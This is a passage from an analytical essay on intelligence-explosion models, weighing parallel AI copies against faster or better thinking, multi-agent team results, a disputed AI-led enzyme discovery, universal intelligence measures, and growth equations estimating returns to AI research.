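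In Solomonoff's equations, a research community twice as large makes progress twice as fast. Much of the debate over copies is about whether that is true.

### Work that divides

According to the Lifeboat Foundation, a futurist organisation, Bostrom thought that collectives do best on problems that a group can break into parts, pursue in parallel and verify independently. For example, a hundred proofreaders can each take one volume of an encyclopedia, and a mistake in one volume doesn't affect the others. A group can't work in parallel on a proof in which every step depends on the one before.

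Most projects combine work that can be divided among copies with work that has to happen in sequence. If a tenth of the work is sequential, 100 copies finish about nine times as fast as one, and no number of copies can finish more than ten times as fast.

*Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. A person who ran ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. By this reasoning, a fast system can do anything a comparable collective can, since it can work through the parts in turn without having to communicate. Groups do combine people with different knowledge, but one fast system could also try different approaches one after another. In practice, increasing speed is harder than adding copies. Doubling the number of copies takes twice as many chips, while doubling the speed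 of each copy takes better chips or better software.

A group may also do more work without making better choices, and Hutter doubts that larger groups make more intelligent decisions. Yudkowsky looks for evidence in a 1999 chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet against "the World". More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated them, and a fifth master gave advice. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never worked so hard in his life.

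The World played far better than its best members could have played alone, so numbers clearly helped. But it had thousands of brains to Kasparov's one and still lost, which Yudkowsky took as a sign of how badly human groups combine their thinking. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the evidence substantially. The evidence would be weak anyway, because most of the voters were far below Kasparov's level, whereas an AI company would be making copies of its best system.

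### Stepping on toes

Researchers get in each other's way. They duplicate work, chase the same ideas and spend time keeping up with one another. Economists represent this loss with an exponent, λ (lambda), and call it the stepping-on-toes effect. If N is the number of researchers and s is the speed at which they work, then

rate of progress ∝ s × N^λ.

When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress, but when λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many make only ten times the progress. Running the original researchers a hundred times faster avoids this loss because it adds no researchers who could get in each other's way. They can do a century of work in a year if their experiments speed up too.

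| λ | Progress with 100 times the researchers | Progress with researchers 100 times as fast | Increase in researchers that matches a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 100 | × 100 | × 10 |
| 0.75 | × 32 | × 100 | × 22 |
| 0.5 | × 10 | × 100 | × 100 |
| 0.25 | × 3.2 | × 100 | × 10,000 |

The loss comes from researchers duplicating each other's work, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a field has 100 promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers will cover nine or ten different ideas, and 20 will cover about 18, so doubling a small group nearly doubles the result. A hundred researchers will cover only about 63 ideas, because many of them pick the same ones, and 200 will cover about 87. The λ that fits the step from 10 to 20 is 0.93, but for the step from 100 to 200 it is 0.45. Anyone who measured λ on small teams would be too optimistic about large ones.

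If the researchers shared a list and crossed off each idea that somebody had taken, 100 researchers would cover all 100 ideas. A 101st researcher would have nothing new to do until some of those ideas had led to others. Better coordination can therefore prevent duplicated work without fixing a shortage of ideas that are ready to work on.

Stepping on toes slows Solomonoff's loop but doesn't stop it. With λ in his equations, growth depends on the community's size to the power 1 + λ instead of its square. If each year's spending could buy a second human-sized community at the starting price, a λ of 0.5 delays the date at which the equations reach infinity from about 4.5 years away to about 9.5. With a hundredth of the spending, the delay is from about 21.5 years to about 29. The date stays finite for any λ above zero, but only because Solomonoff assumed that each halving of the price would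 take the same amount of work as the last.

### What could fix the value of λ

The history of science seems at first to point to a very low value of λ. Yudkowsky thinks an extra decade does far more for a field than extra people do. In his judgement, the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though there were vastly more scientists in the later period. He admits that he knows most fields only from a distance. A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* estimated from four lists of significant advances that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The commenter guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about as much, which would leave the total number of advances unchanged and, taken at face value, make λ roughly zero.

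Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the problems themselves had become harder. For the first graphene paper, which led to a Nobel Prize, researchers put a flake on a surface, attached a few wires and took measurements. Some years later, to publish an experiment, researchers had to stack graphene and boron nitride in a precise sandwich, wire it up and then destroy the surface underneath. The commenter had done one of the easy experiments, and nobody could get credit for repeating it.

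Historical totals aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. If the number of scientists rises a thousandfold while the rate of discovery stays the same, λ could be 0 with discoveries no harder to make, 0.5 with discoveries about 32 times harder, or 1 with discoveries a thousand times harder. The lists are also a problem because the people who compile them tend to pick the highlights of each period, and every period has some.

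Measuring λ would require groups of different sizes to work on the same problem, at the same time and from the same starting knowledge. This is hard to arrange with human scientists, who have different training and hear about each other's results. It should be much easier with AI systems. A laboratory could start groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies from the same state, give each group enough computing power for its experiments, and compare their progress.

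### Copies are not colleagues

Even a good estimate for human scientists might not apply to AI systems. Yudkowsky sets out several possible explanations for why science gains so little from extra people. One is that discoveries build on one another and only a few are within reach at any time, in which case copies of an AI system would do hardly better than people. Another is that human institutions limit progress. He mentions Max Planck's remark that new theories win because their opponents die. He also wonders whether an organisation has room for only a handful of people who feel that their work matters, though he says the mechanism behind this idea is not very plausible. He favours institutional explanations, which need not apply to a single AI system spreading onto more hardware.

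He has a fair case about communication and training. Scientists exchange ideas through speech and writing, and each listener or reader has to rebuild the idea from the words. None of Kasparov's opponents could analyse a position and then pass that exact state of mind to a hundred others to examine different continuations. AI copies that share memory might do something close to this. They also need no schooling or sleep.

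Solomonoff went further in an afterthought to his article, writing that multiplying a machine's capacity by n should raise its scientific productivity by much more than n, because all its parts could communicate in full detail. In the formula, that would be a λ above 1. His only evidence was the observation that scientists who communicate well achieve more together than apart. His claim also concerns one large machine with closely connected parts, not 10,000 separate copies sending each other messages.

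However, neither of them stresses that copies of one AI system, given the same problem, are likely to favour the same idea and overlook the same flaw, whereas people who trained in different places will often try different things. In the example with 100 ideas, copies that all preferred the same one would cover only that idea, however many copies there were. Developers can get copies to try different approaches by giving them different instructions or material to read, but this works only as far as the system can think differently when told to. So λ could be higher or lower for copies than for people, depending largely on how somebody organised them.

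### When many tries can replace ability

Copies can sometimes make up for a lack of skill. Suppose that one try at a problem succeeds with probability p, that k copies try independently, and that a reliable checker recognises a right answer. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each copy has a 1% chance of success, 100 copies together succeed 63% of the time and 300 succeed 95% of the time. Someone who sees only the final answer can't distinguish the 100 copies from one system that is right 63% of the time. But if each copy has no chance of success, adding more doesn't help.

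An average success rate can hide this limit. Suppose a system solves 1% of problems on the first try because it has a 2% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. A hundred tries would then solve 43% of the problems, instead of the 63% they would solve if every problem had a 1% chance per try. Even a million tries couldn't solve more than half.

The checker matters as much as the number of tries. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 1% of tries are right, about half the answers it accepts are wrong. If only 0.01% are right, about 99% of the accepted answers are wrong. Running more copies produces more accepted answers, but the same share of them will be wrong.

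This also explains why Bostrom's condition includes checking each part independently. Take a problem with ten steps, each of which a copy gets right 1% of the time. If somebody can check each step before the next begins, all ten steps take about 1,000 tries on average. If they can check only the finished result, a try at the whole problem has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being right.

Experiments on language models are consistent with this. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a coding model up to 250 attempts at each of several real software bugs and checked its fixes with automatic tests. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. They also gave a small model up to 10,000 attempts at each of several mathematics problems and compared its answers with the known ones. At least one answer was right for 83% of the problems after 100 attempts, and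 for 98% after 10,000. But when a majority vote or an automated score chose the final answer, the extra attempts added only about one percentage point, because these methods often failed to pick out the right answers the model had produced.

McFadyen and colleagues found a smaller gap of the same kind when they tested much stronger models on Humanity's Last Exam. Those models made their attempts in sequence, so a fast system can benefit from repeated tries too. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most of the recent discoveries made with AI have come in areas where checking is relatively fast, such as mathematics, where agents are solving several of Paul Erdős's old problems a month.

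In a loop of self-improvement, copies are therefore most useful where AI research has quick, reliable tests. It is easy to confirm that a change makes a program run faster. But if the only real test of an idea is to train a large model, each test takes a lot of computing power, and the number of copies no longer limits progress.

### Teams of agents

In the simplest case, copies work separately on one problem. Developers also build teams of AI agents that divide a task, exchange messages and combine their results.

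Anthropic described one such team in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 broke a question into parts and gave them to several agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which searched at the same time. On Anthropic's own test of research questions, the team scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 working alone. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a separate test of web browsing, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained most of the differences in performance. Some of the team's advantage may therefore have come from doing more work, which a single agent could also have done if allowed to use more tokens.

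Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) controlled for this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving single agents and small teams the same tools and token budgets. They compared 180 combinations of model, task and type of team.

| Task | Effect of using a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 81% better with a coordinating agent |
| Web browsing | 9% better when agents talked directly, almost no gain with a coordinator |
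| Step-by-step planning in a crafting game | 39% to 70% worse with every type of team |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can look at revenue while another looks at costs. In the crafting game, each move changes which moves are possible next, so messages between agents took up tokens that a single agent could have used for planning. Using a team also tended to stop helping once a single agent could manage about 45% of a task.

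A fall of 39% or more is worse than the formula with λ allows. Even with λ at zero, extra researchers add nothing, whereas here they did harm. The formula assumes that each researcher brings their own resources, but on a fixed budget each new team member leaves less for the others. These results are from 2025, and later models may well coordinate better.

### The search with 950 agents

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported that a far larger group of copies of the company's AI model Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system comes with a pattern of repeated DNA much like the repeats that led biologists to the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

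About 950 agents went through more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours, as Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports. They picked out 3,500 candidates involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed these to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) adds that a single agent spotted the repeats by eye.

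The job suits parallel copies almost perfectly. Each agent can examine a sequence without waiting for another to finish, and only one agent needs to notice something odd. If all 950 worked throughout, they put in nearly 20,000 hours, which would have taken a single agent more than two years. A tenth as many agents might have finished the job in nine days. A single run can't show whether they would have, so we can learn little about λ from it.

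Researchers soon disputed how much credit the agents deserved. An expert at the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been sharing its work with Claude and that the new finding matched that work (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The finding was still controversial in October (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

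If the Copenhagen team's work did help the agents, the agents did less of the hardest part, deciding where to look. The copies would still have done a lot of work quickly by going through the sequences, but this would be much weaker evidence that adding copies can replace a scientist's judgement about what is worth searching for. Perfil reports that the rival researchers say they had been studying these structures since 2022. Comparing those four years with the agents' 21 hours is unfair to the researchers, because they did not spend that time reading through a database.

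The rest of the research didn't go at the same pace either. Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the company's experts don't know what the enzyme system does. Finding out takes laboratory experiments, which 9,500 agents would not speed up.

### A social explosion

Some writers think an intelligence explosion would consist of many systems organised together. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence has many dimensions and has always depended on interaction, and they reject the picture of one enormous mind improving itself. In their account, each earlier leap came from a new kind of group, while individual brains changed little. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let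 institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy.

Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents. An agent facing a hard problem can already copy itself, give the copies different subtasks and merge the results. A copy that gets stuck can do the same. They conclude that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents, with defined roles and rules for settling disagreements, as into the agents themselves.

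Their most specific evidence concerns single models. In earlier work, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others studied the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and found that it resembles a debate in which different points of view question and correct each other. When the researchers prompted the models to debate internally more, accuracy on hard problems rose. Models also increasingly reason this way when their training rewards only right answers.

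This supports the idea that disagreement improves reasoning. It gives less support to the idea that the future belongs to large populations, because these debates take place inside one system, one token after another. If a single model can supply several points of view, variety is no reason to prefer many copies to one fast copy, much as *Superintelligence 5* suggested.

The historical examples have a similar weakness. Human groups gained by pooling what different people had seen and learned, but copies of one model start with nothing different to pool. They would first have to learn different things, for example by working on different problems for a while. The earlier leaps also took thousands of years, so we can't infer from them how fast the next one would be.

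Even if Evans and colleagues are right, Good's loop is still possible. It needs something that can design better machines, and a society of agents could do that as well as a single mind could. On their account, such a society could improve by finding better ways to divide work, check results and decide whom to believe, as well as by adding members. Those changes would let a fixed number of copies do more, but the agents would have to be clever enough to think of them.

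## Better thinking: what speed and numbers do not supply

Quality is whatever difference in performance remains when speed, information and the number of copies stay fixed. It could be a real kind of improvement or just a name for what the other three don't explain. One way to find out is to look for a task that a weaker system can't do no matter how much time, how much data or how many copies it has.

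Such tasks are easy to find if the weaker system is simple enough. For example, a program that can only fit straight lines to data will do badly on points from the curve y = x² between −1 and 1. The best line is flat, at a height of one third, and its typical error is about 0.3. A billion more points won't reduce that error, and neither will a faster chip or a thousand copies of the program, which would all draw the same line. A program that can fit parabolas needs only three points. Similarly, Hutter notes that many real AI algorithms do better with more computing power but level off below the best possible result on realistic learning problems.

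People and general-purpose computers have no such limit in principle, because anyone who can follow instructions can carry out any computation, given enough paper and time. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* takes this idea further by imagining a future in which any mind that reaches the human level can think anything thinkable, so there are no superintelligences. Yudkowsky replies that a person who can't understand linear algebra could, if immortal and never bored, simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape and still not understand linear algebra. Somebody would also have to supply the description of von Neumann, so the better thinking would come from that description rather than from the person following it.

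Almost any system can do almost anything with unlimited time, so the test needs a deadline to be useful. Suppose one method of solving a puzzle of size n takes 2ⁿ steps and a better method takes n³.

| Size of puzzle | Steps with the weaker method | Steps with the better method | Speed-up the weaker method needs to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 | 1.02 times |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 64,000 | 17 million times |
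| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ times |

The better method barely helps on small puzzles, but on large ones no realistic amount of hardware can replace it. With the weaker method, a machine a thousand times faster can solve puzzles only ten units larger in the same time.

Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs that always give the same answers is more intelligent, and he finds it hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence. The two methods in the table also give the same answers, and a user would notice the better method's advantage only as a shorter wait. But that advantage is quality, because the better method does different thinking.

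### Whether one form can build the others

Bostrom believes that some problems require better thinking, not just faster thinking or more thinkers. In *Forms of Superintelligence*, the third chapter of his 2014 book, he describes these problems as having many interdependent parts and no way to check the steps separately. They may also need concepts too deep for people to discover. He doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could have written the equal of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

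Bostrom defines a system's direct reach as what it can do with its present abilities. Its indirect reach also includes what it could do after building something better. He claims that the speed, collective and quality forms of superintelligence all have the same indirect reach, because each could in time develop the technology to create the others. He adds that humans have the same indirect reach if they can eventually create any form of superintelligence.

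Bostrom's speed superintelligence thinks as a human does, only faster, so it can build a quality superintelligence only if human thinking is good enough for the job. Most of the argument depends on this condition. A chimpanzee's mind running a million times faster presumably could not build one. The computer scientist J. S. Hall points out that even if people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine can build its own equal, it doesn't follow that either can keep improving without limit.

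A chain of builders could also stall, as in Chalmers's case of diminishing returns, where the gains never total more than about 21%. Making every system a thousand times faster would get the chain close to that limit a thousand times sooner, but it wouldn't raise the limit. More copies wouldn't raise it either, unless a group of systems could build something that no single member could.

Evolution may be the best evidence on Bostrom's side, though he doesn't use it for this purpose in the chapter. Evolution has no understanding, yet it built human brains from much simpler ones. It took enormous numbers of organisms and about 550 million years from the first complex animals, and it had a dependable test, because organisms that worked badly left fewer descendants. So a builder can produce better thinking than its own if it can try enough variations and tell which ones work. This supports the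 claim that one form could *eventually* lead to another, but it doesn't suggest that this would happen quickly.

Large human groups also have an advantage over copies of one AI system, because people vary and a larger population contains rarer talents. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet like ours with a million times as many people. If one person in ten billion is a genius of Newton's calibre, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them at once. A million copies of one AI system would include a genius of that calibre only if the original system were one.

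### A universal measure of intelligence

Comparing systems one task at a time never yields an overall measure of quality. Legg and Hutter's formula for an overall score, which they set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), is the most ambitious attempt to supply one. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, puzzle or situation that a computer program could describe, and it sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. The score is

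Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there are only three environments, with descriptions of 2, 3 and 10 bits, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A simple learner that earns 0.5 in the first two and nothing in the third scores about 0.19. A specialist that earns the full reward in the third and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. Legg and Hutter likewise rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

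Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. The score's upper bound matters more for the intelligence explosion. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and every future that might follow. No computer could run it. Since the score can't exceed 1, Hutter says that at face value an intelligence explosion is impossible. His simplest example is a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe games. Perfect play is easy to learn there, and players who have learned it can't improve by thinking faster.

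The bound is a weak obstacle. It doesn't say how far people are below the top, and Hutter doubts that they are close to it, though he can't rule it out. He also notes that a tiny lead might decide everything, as in a race won by a fraction of a second. In addition, the score barely registers progress on complicated tasks. If designing AI systems is an environment that takes at least 1,000 bits to describe, going from useless to perfect at it adds at most about 10⁻³⁰¹ to the score. An explosion in that ability would be invisible on this scale unless it brought improvements in much simpler environments as well. (Whether stretching a bounded scale can turn slow progress into an explosion is a separate matter.)

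The weights are a more serious problem, because the length of a description depends on the programming language (technically, the reference machine). Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected this to matter little for highly intelligent ones. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the effect can be as large as possible.

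In one proof, Leike and Hutter take the first action that AIXI chooses and define an environment that gives no reward ever again after that action but full reward after any other. They then choose weights that give this environment 99.9% of the total, so AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They use a related construction to show that an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call such reference machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify the natural ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects an earlier step, the appeal to Occam's razor that led Legg and Hutter to favour simple environments.

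Comparing agents without weighting the environments doesn't rank them either. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's, and another does the reverse. This result doesn't rule out Good's ultraintelligent machine, because it has to beat people only at human intellectual activities, which exclude environments invented to punish it.

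The formula also leaves out how much computation an agent uses. An environment waits for each action, so an agent gets the same score whether it answers in a second or a century. This partly suits a measure of quality, because speeding up an agent without changing its answers doesn't raise its score. But an agent that reaches good answers by checking every possibility scores as well as one that sees them at once. Legg and Hutter did this deliberately, arguing that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. That seems right about the word "intelligence", but the size of the rat's brain would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know whether it could design a better rat with a fixed amount of computation.

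### Humans and chimpanzees

Most writers turn to biology for evidence that quality can make a large difference. Hutter observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, even if we can't say exactly why. The comparison with chimpanzees is more informative because chimpanzee brains are so similar to ours.

Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzees', but Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference in ability is "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that it comes from how the brain works rather than how big it is. He argues that if enlarging the brain of the early hominid *Australopithecus* fourfold had been enough to produce a human, humans would probably have evolved much sooner, because natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. Other examples also suggest that size alone doesn't determine ability. Elephants and whales have larger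 brains than we do, and von Neumann doesn't seem to have needed a brain even twice the average size.

The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so when better algorithms let it do the same work with less tissue, hominids could have saved energy by evolving smaller brains. Their brains grew instead, and Yudkowsky also concludes from this that better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. If AI systems are similar, an improvement in quality would also raise the return on adding chips. But Yudkowsky admits that we can learn very little from the record about how large such returns are.

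The rival explanation is that people achieve more because there are many more of them and they share what they learn. No single person could have invented writing, discovered electricity and then landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky sets out this view, although he doesn't hold it. Suppose that ancestral apes passed on none of their knowledge, and that humans then began to pass on 1%. A thousand such humans might achieve more than a hundred million apes. Going from 1% to 100% might add much less than that first step did. In that case, most of our advantage came from starting to pass on knowledge, which could happen only once, and a machine couldn't repeat the gain by having a better brain.

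His first reply is that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills from one brain to another for a million years. He also notes that the printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing, which would be odd if sharing knowledge could bring a large gain only once. Finally, he finds it hard to believe that a species as young as ours has already passed every important threshold.

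Bostrom offers more direct evidence. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of the abilities that set humans apart, so these abilities don't depend on a large population. Chimpanzees and dolphins don't acquire them even after intensive training by people. The evidence from isolated bands is a good reply to the claim that numbers explain everything, but it is less decisive against culture as the explanation, because even an isolated band inherits language and skills from countless earlier generations. The trained animals are better evidence on that point, since they had access to human culture but could absorb only a little of it.

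The two explanations are also compatible. The most important improvement in the human brain may have been the ability to learn from others through language. Bostrom says that without this ability we might have been just another ape living in harmony with nature. On this reading, a difference in quality came first and made possible a much larger gain from numbers.

But AI systems can't repeat that particular gain, because language models already learn from an enormous written record. A further jump of the same size would need some other missing ability. Bostrom suggests that such abilities exist, by analogy with congenital amusia. People with this condition can't recognise a simple tune, though they are normal in most other ways, and all humans may lack other talents just as completely. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody can say what those talents are or how hard they would be to build.

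### Exchanging training for thinking time

Researchers can measure how far extra computation makes up for weaker thinking in AI systems. They can use computing power to train a better model, or to let a model think longer or try more often when it answers. If one use could always replace the other at a fixed rate, the quality of a model's thinking would be little more than stored computation. By 2024, researchers had found that small models given many tries could match or beat larger ones on some tasks, and later studies examined the rate of exchange more closely.

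*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested versions of one model, OLMo-2-32B, saved at different stages of its training, on an adversarial version of a school mathematics test. When a model finished its answer, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Versions with more training needed less computation while answering to get a given number of questions right, so answering time and training could replace each other within the range tested.

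Getting better answers through longer reasoning can take much more computation. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared standard models with reasoning models of the same size, trained on the same material. The reasoning models did better in 28 of 40 comparisons, but they took more computation to run because their outputs were 7 to 15 times longer. On general multiple-choice questions, a standard model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) matched a reasoning model with 3 billion while using a fifth of the training computation.

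The larger model probably also used less computation. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so if standard models of both sizes write answers of similar length, the small reasoning model used about three to six times as much computation per answer as the larger model. On open-ended tasks, the reasoning models came much closer to the best available trade-off.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, reached a conclusion that favours small models. They studied 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, all tiny by current standards, on eight simple tasks. In the comparison below, every model had the same training budget and the same budget for answering, so a smaller model could train on more text and try each question more times. A model with 37 million parameters got about 27 tries at each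 question, while one with 901 million got one.

| Task | Larger model, fewer tries | Smaller model, longer training, more tries |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.4% | 57.9% |
| Finding a missing word (LAMBADA) | 27.3% | 49.9% |
| Recalling simple facts | 5.8% | 14.6% |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.22% | 1.2% |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 0.07% | 0.14% |

The smaller models scored higher on all eight tasks, but a question counted as solved if any try was right, which assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. On the science tests, the extra tries helped very little. Training on examples of the task helped far more, raising the best small model's score on SciQ from 1.2% to 66.8%. Some of that gain probably came from learning the expected answer format, which repeated tries had not supplied.

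Roberts and colleagues describe their results with two formulas, which give different predictions for unlimited tries. In one, the error is the sum of separate terms for the model's size, its training data and the number of tries. More tries shrink only their own term, so they can never make up for a small model's size. In the other, every question has some chance of success, so enough tries solve everything. Both formulas fit the measurements fairly well, with average errors of 2.8% and 8.4% on models outside the original sample. Experiments with a limited number of tries can't show which formula is right about unlimited tries, and the original test for quality depends on that case.

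Extra answers also become a weaker substitute for extra training as tasks get harder. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) derives this from a simplified mathematical model in which a system generates several answers and a scoring rule picks one. Generating more answers is a better use of resources than more training when the scoring rule is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as difficulty rises.

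*GIM* (2026), a test whose questions each draw on several mental skills, gives more recent figures for large models. It treats each model at each thinking level as a separate test-taker and places them all on one scale of ability. Going from medium to high thinking raised average ability by 0.26 units in logical reasoning, but by only 0.12 to 0.13 in world knowledge and spatial tasks. In the simplest statistical model for such a scale, a gain of 0.26 turns a 50% chance of success into about 56%, and a gain of 0.12 turns it into 53%. The smaller gain in world knowledge is expected, because thinking longer can't recover a fact that a model never learned. For OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Pro, going from high to the highest level added 0.012 units, well within the margin of error.

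Developers can also use extra computation to build a better model instead of a better answer, which is a small version of Bostrom's indirect reach. Suppose that a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 tries and a program can check the answers. Developers can collect the successes and train the model on them. If it then succeeds once in 100 tries, collecting the same number of successes takes a tenth as many tries. Many tries by a weaker system can therefore produce a system that thinks better. The method doesn't work on a problem that the model never solves, unless practice on easier problems first enables the model to solve it occasionally.

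## What grows in the growth equations

Quality has no agreed unit, so most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion instead track how much research a given amount of computing power can do, which is easier to measure. They adapt an equation economists use to describe how technology improves as people work on it.

### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones published that equation in 1995. If A is the level of technology and L is research labour,

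dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β).

Here δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is (it has nothing to do with Chalmers's δ). The exponent λ is the one from the discussion of parallel copies, where a value below 1 means that researchers get in each other's way. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows what β does:

growth rate of A = δ·L^λ / A^β.

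If L stays the same, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so progress slows. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, Jones thought technology had kept growing exponentially because it let the population grow, which supplied more researchers.

AI offers a more direct way to enlarge research labour. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that C is the computing power they run on. Let A now stand for the efficiency of their software, meaning how much research they do per unit of computing power. Then

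L = C·A.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. If better software halved the computing needed for the same work, the same chips could do the work of about 40 million researchers.

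Putting C·A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β).

With a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate of A is now proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and growth is singular. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, A keeps rising but its growth rate falls.

If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^0.1. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. If β is 0.6 instead, the next doubling takes about 7% more time. The table shows how long A takes to reach various levels if the first doubling takes a year.

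| Doublings of A | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 years | 3 years | 3.2 years |
| 10 (a thousandfold rise) | 7.5 years | 10 years | 13.9 years |
| 20 (a millionfold rise) | 11.2 years | 20 years | 41.8 years |
| 30 (a billionfold rise) | 13.1 years | 30 years | 97.5 years |
| Infinitely many | 14.9 years | Never | Never |

After three doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are only five months apart, but one is heading for infinity and the other is fading.

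### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, or r. Growth in the model accelerates if r is above 1. Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β separately. In any period when technology grew at a steady rate, L^λ must have grown as fast as A^β, so the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L equals λ/β. This means r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research labour.

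Tadepalli, for example, pools four sources and finds that the efficiency of AI software has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and research labour at the leading companies about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these figures are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio, r, is 1.07.

Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report for Forethought, from Davidson and Thomas Houlden, from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and from Ege Erdil and colleagues.

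| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI software, several sources | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

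Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The estimates therefore make acceleration plausible but don't show that it would happen.

Even an exact value of r would not determine how quickly progress accelerates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Davidson, Eth and others, averages Ho and Whitfill's results and gets λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

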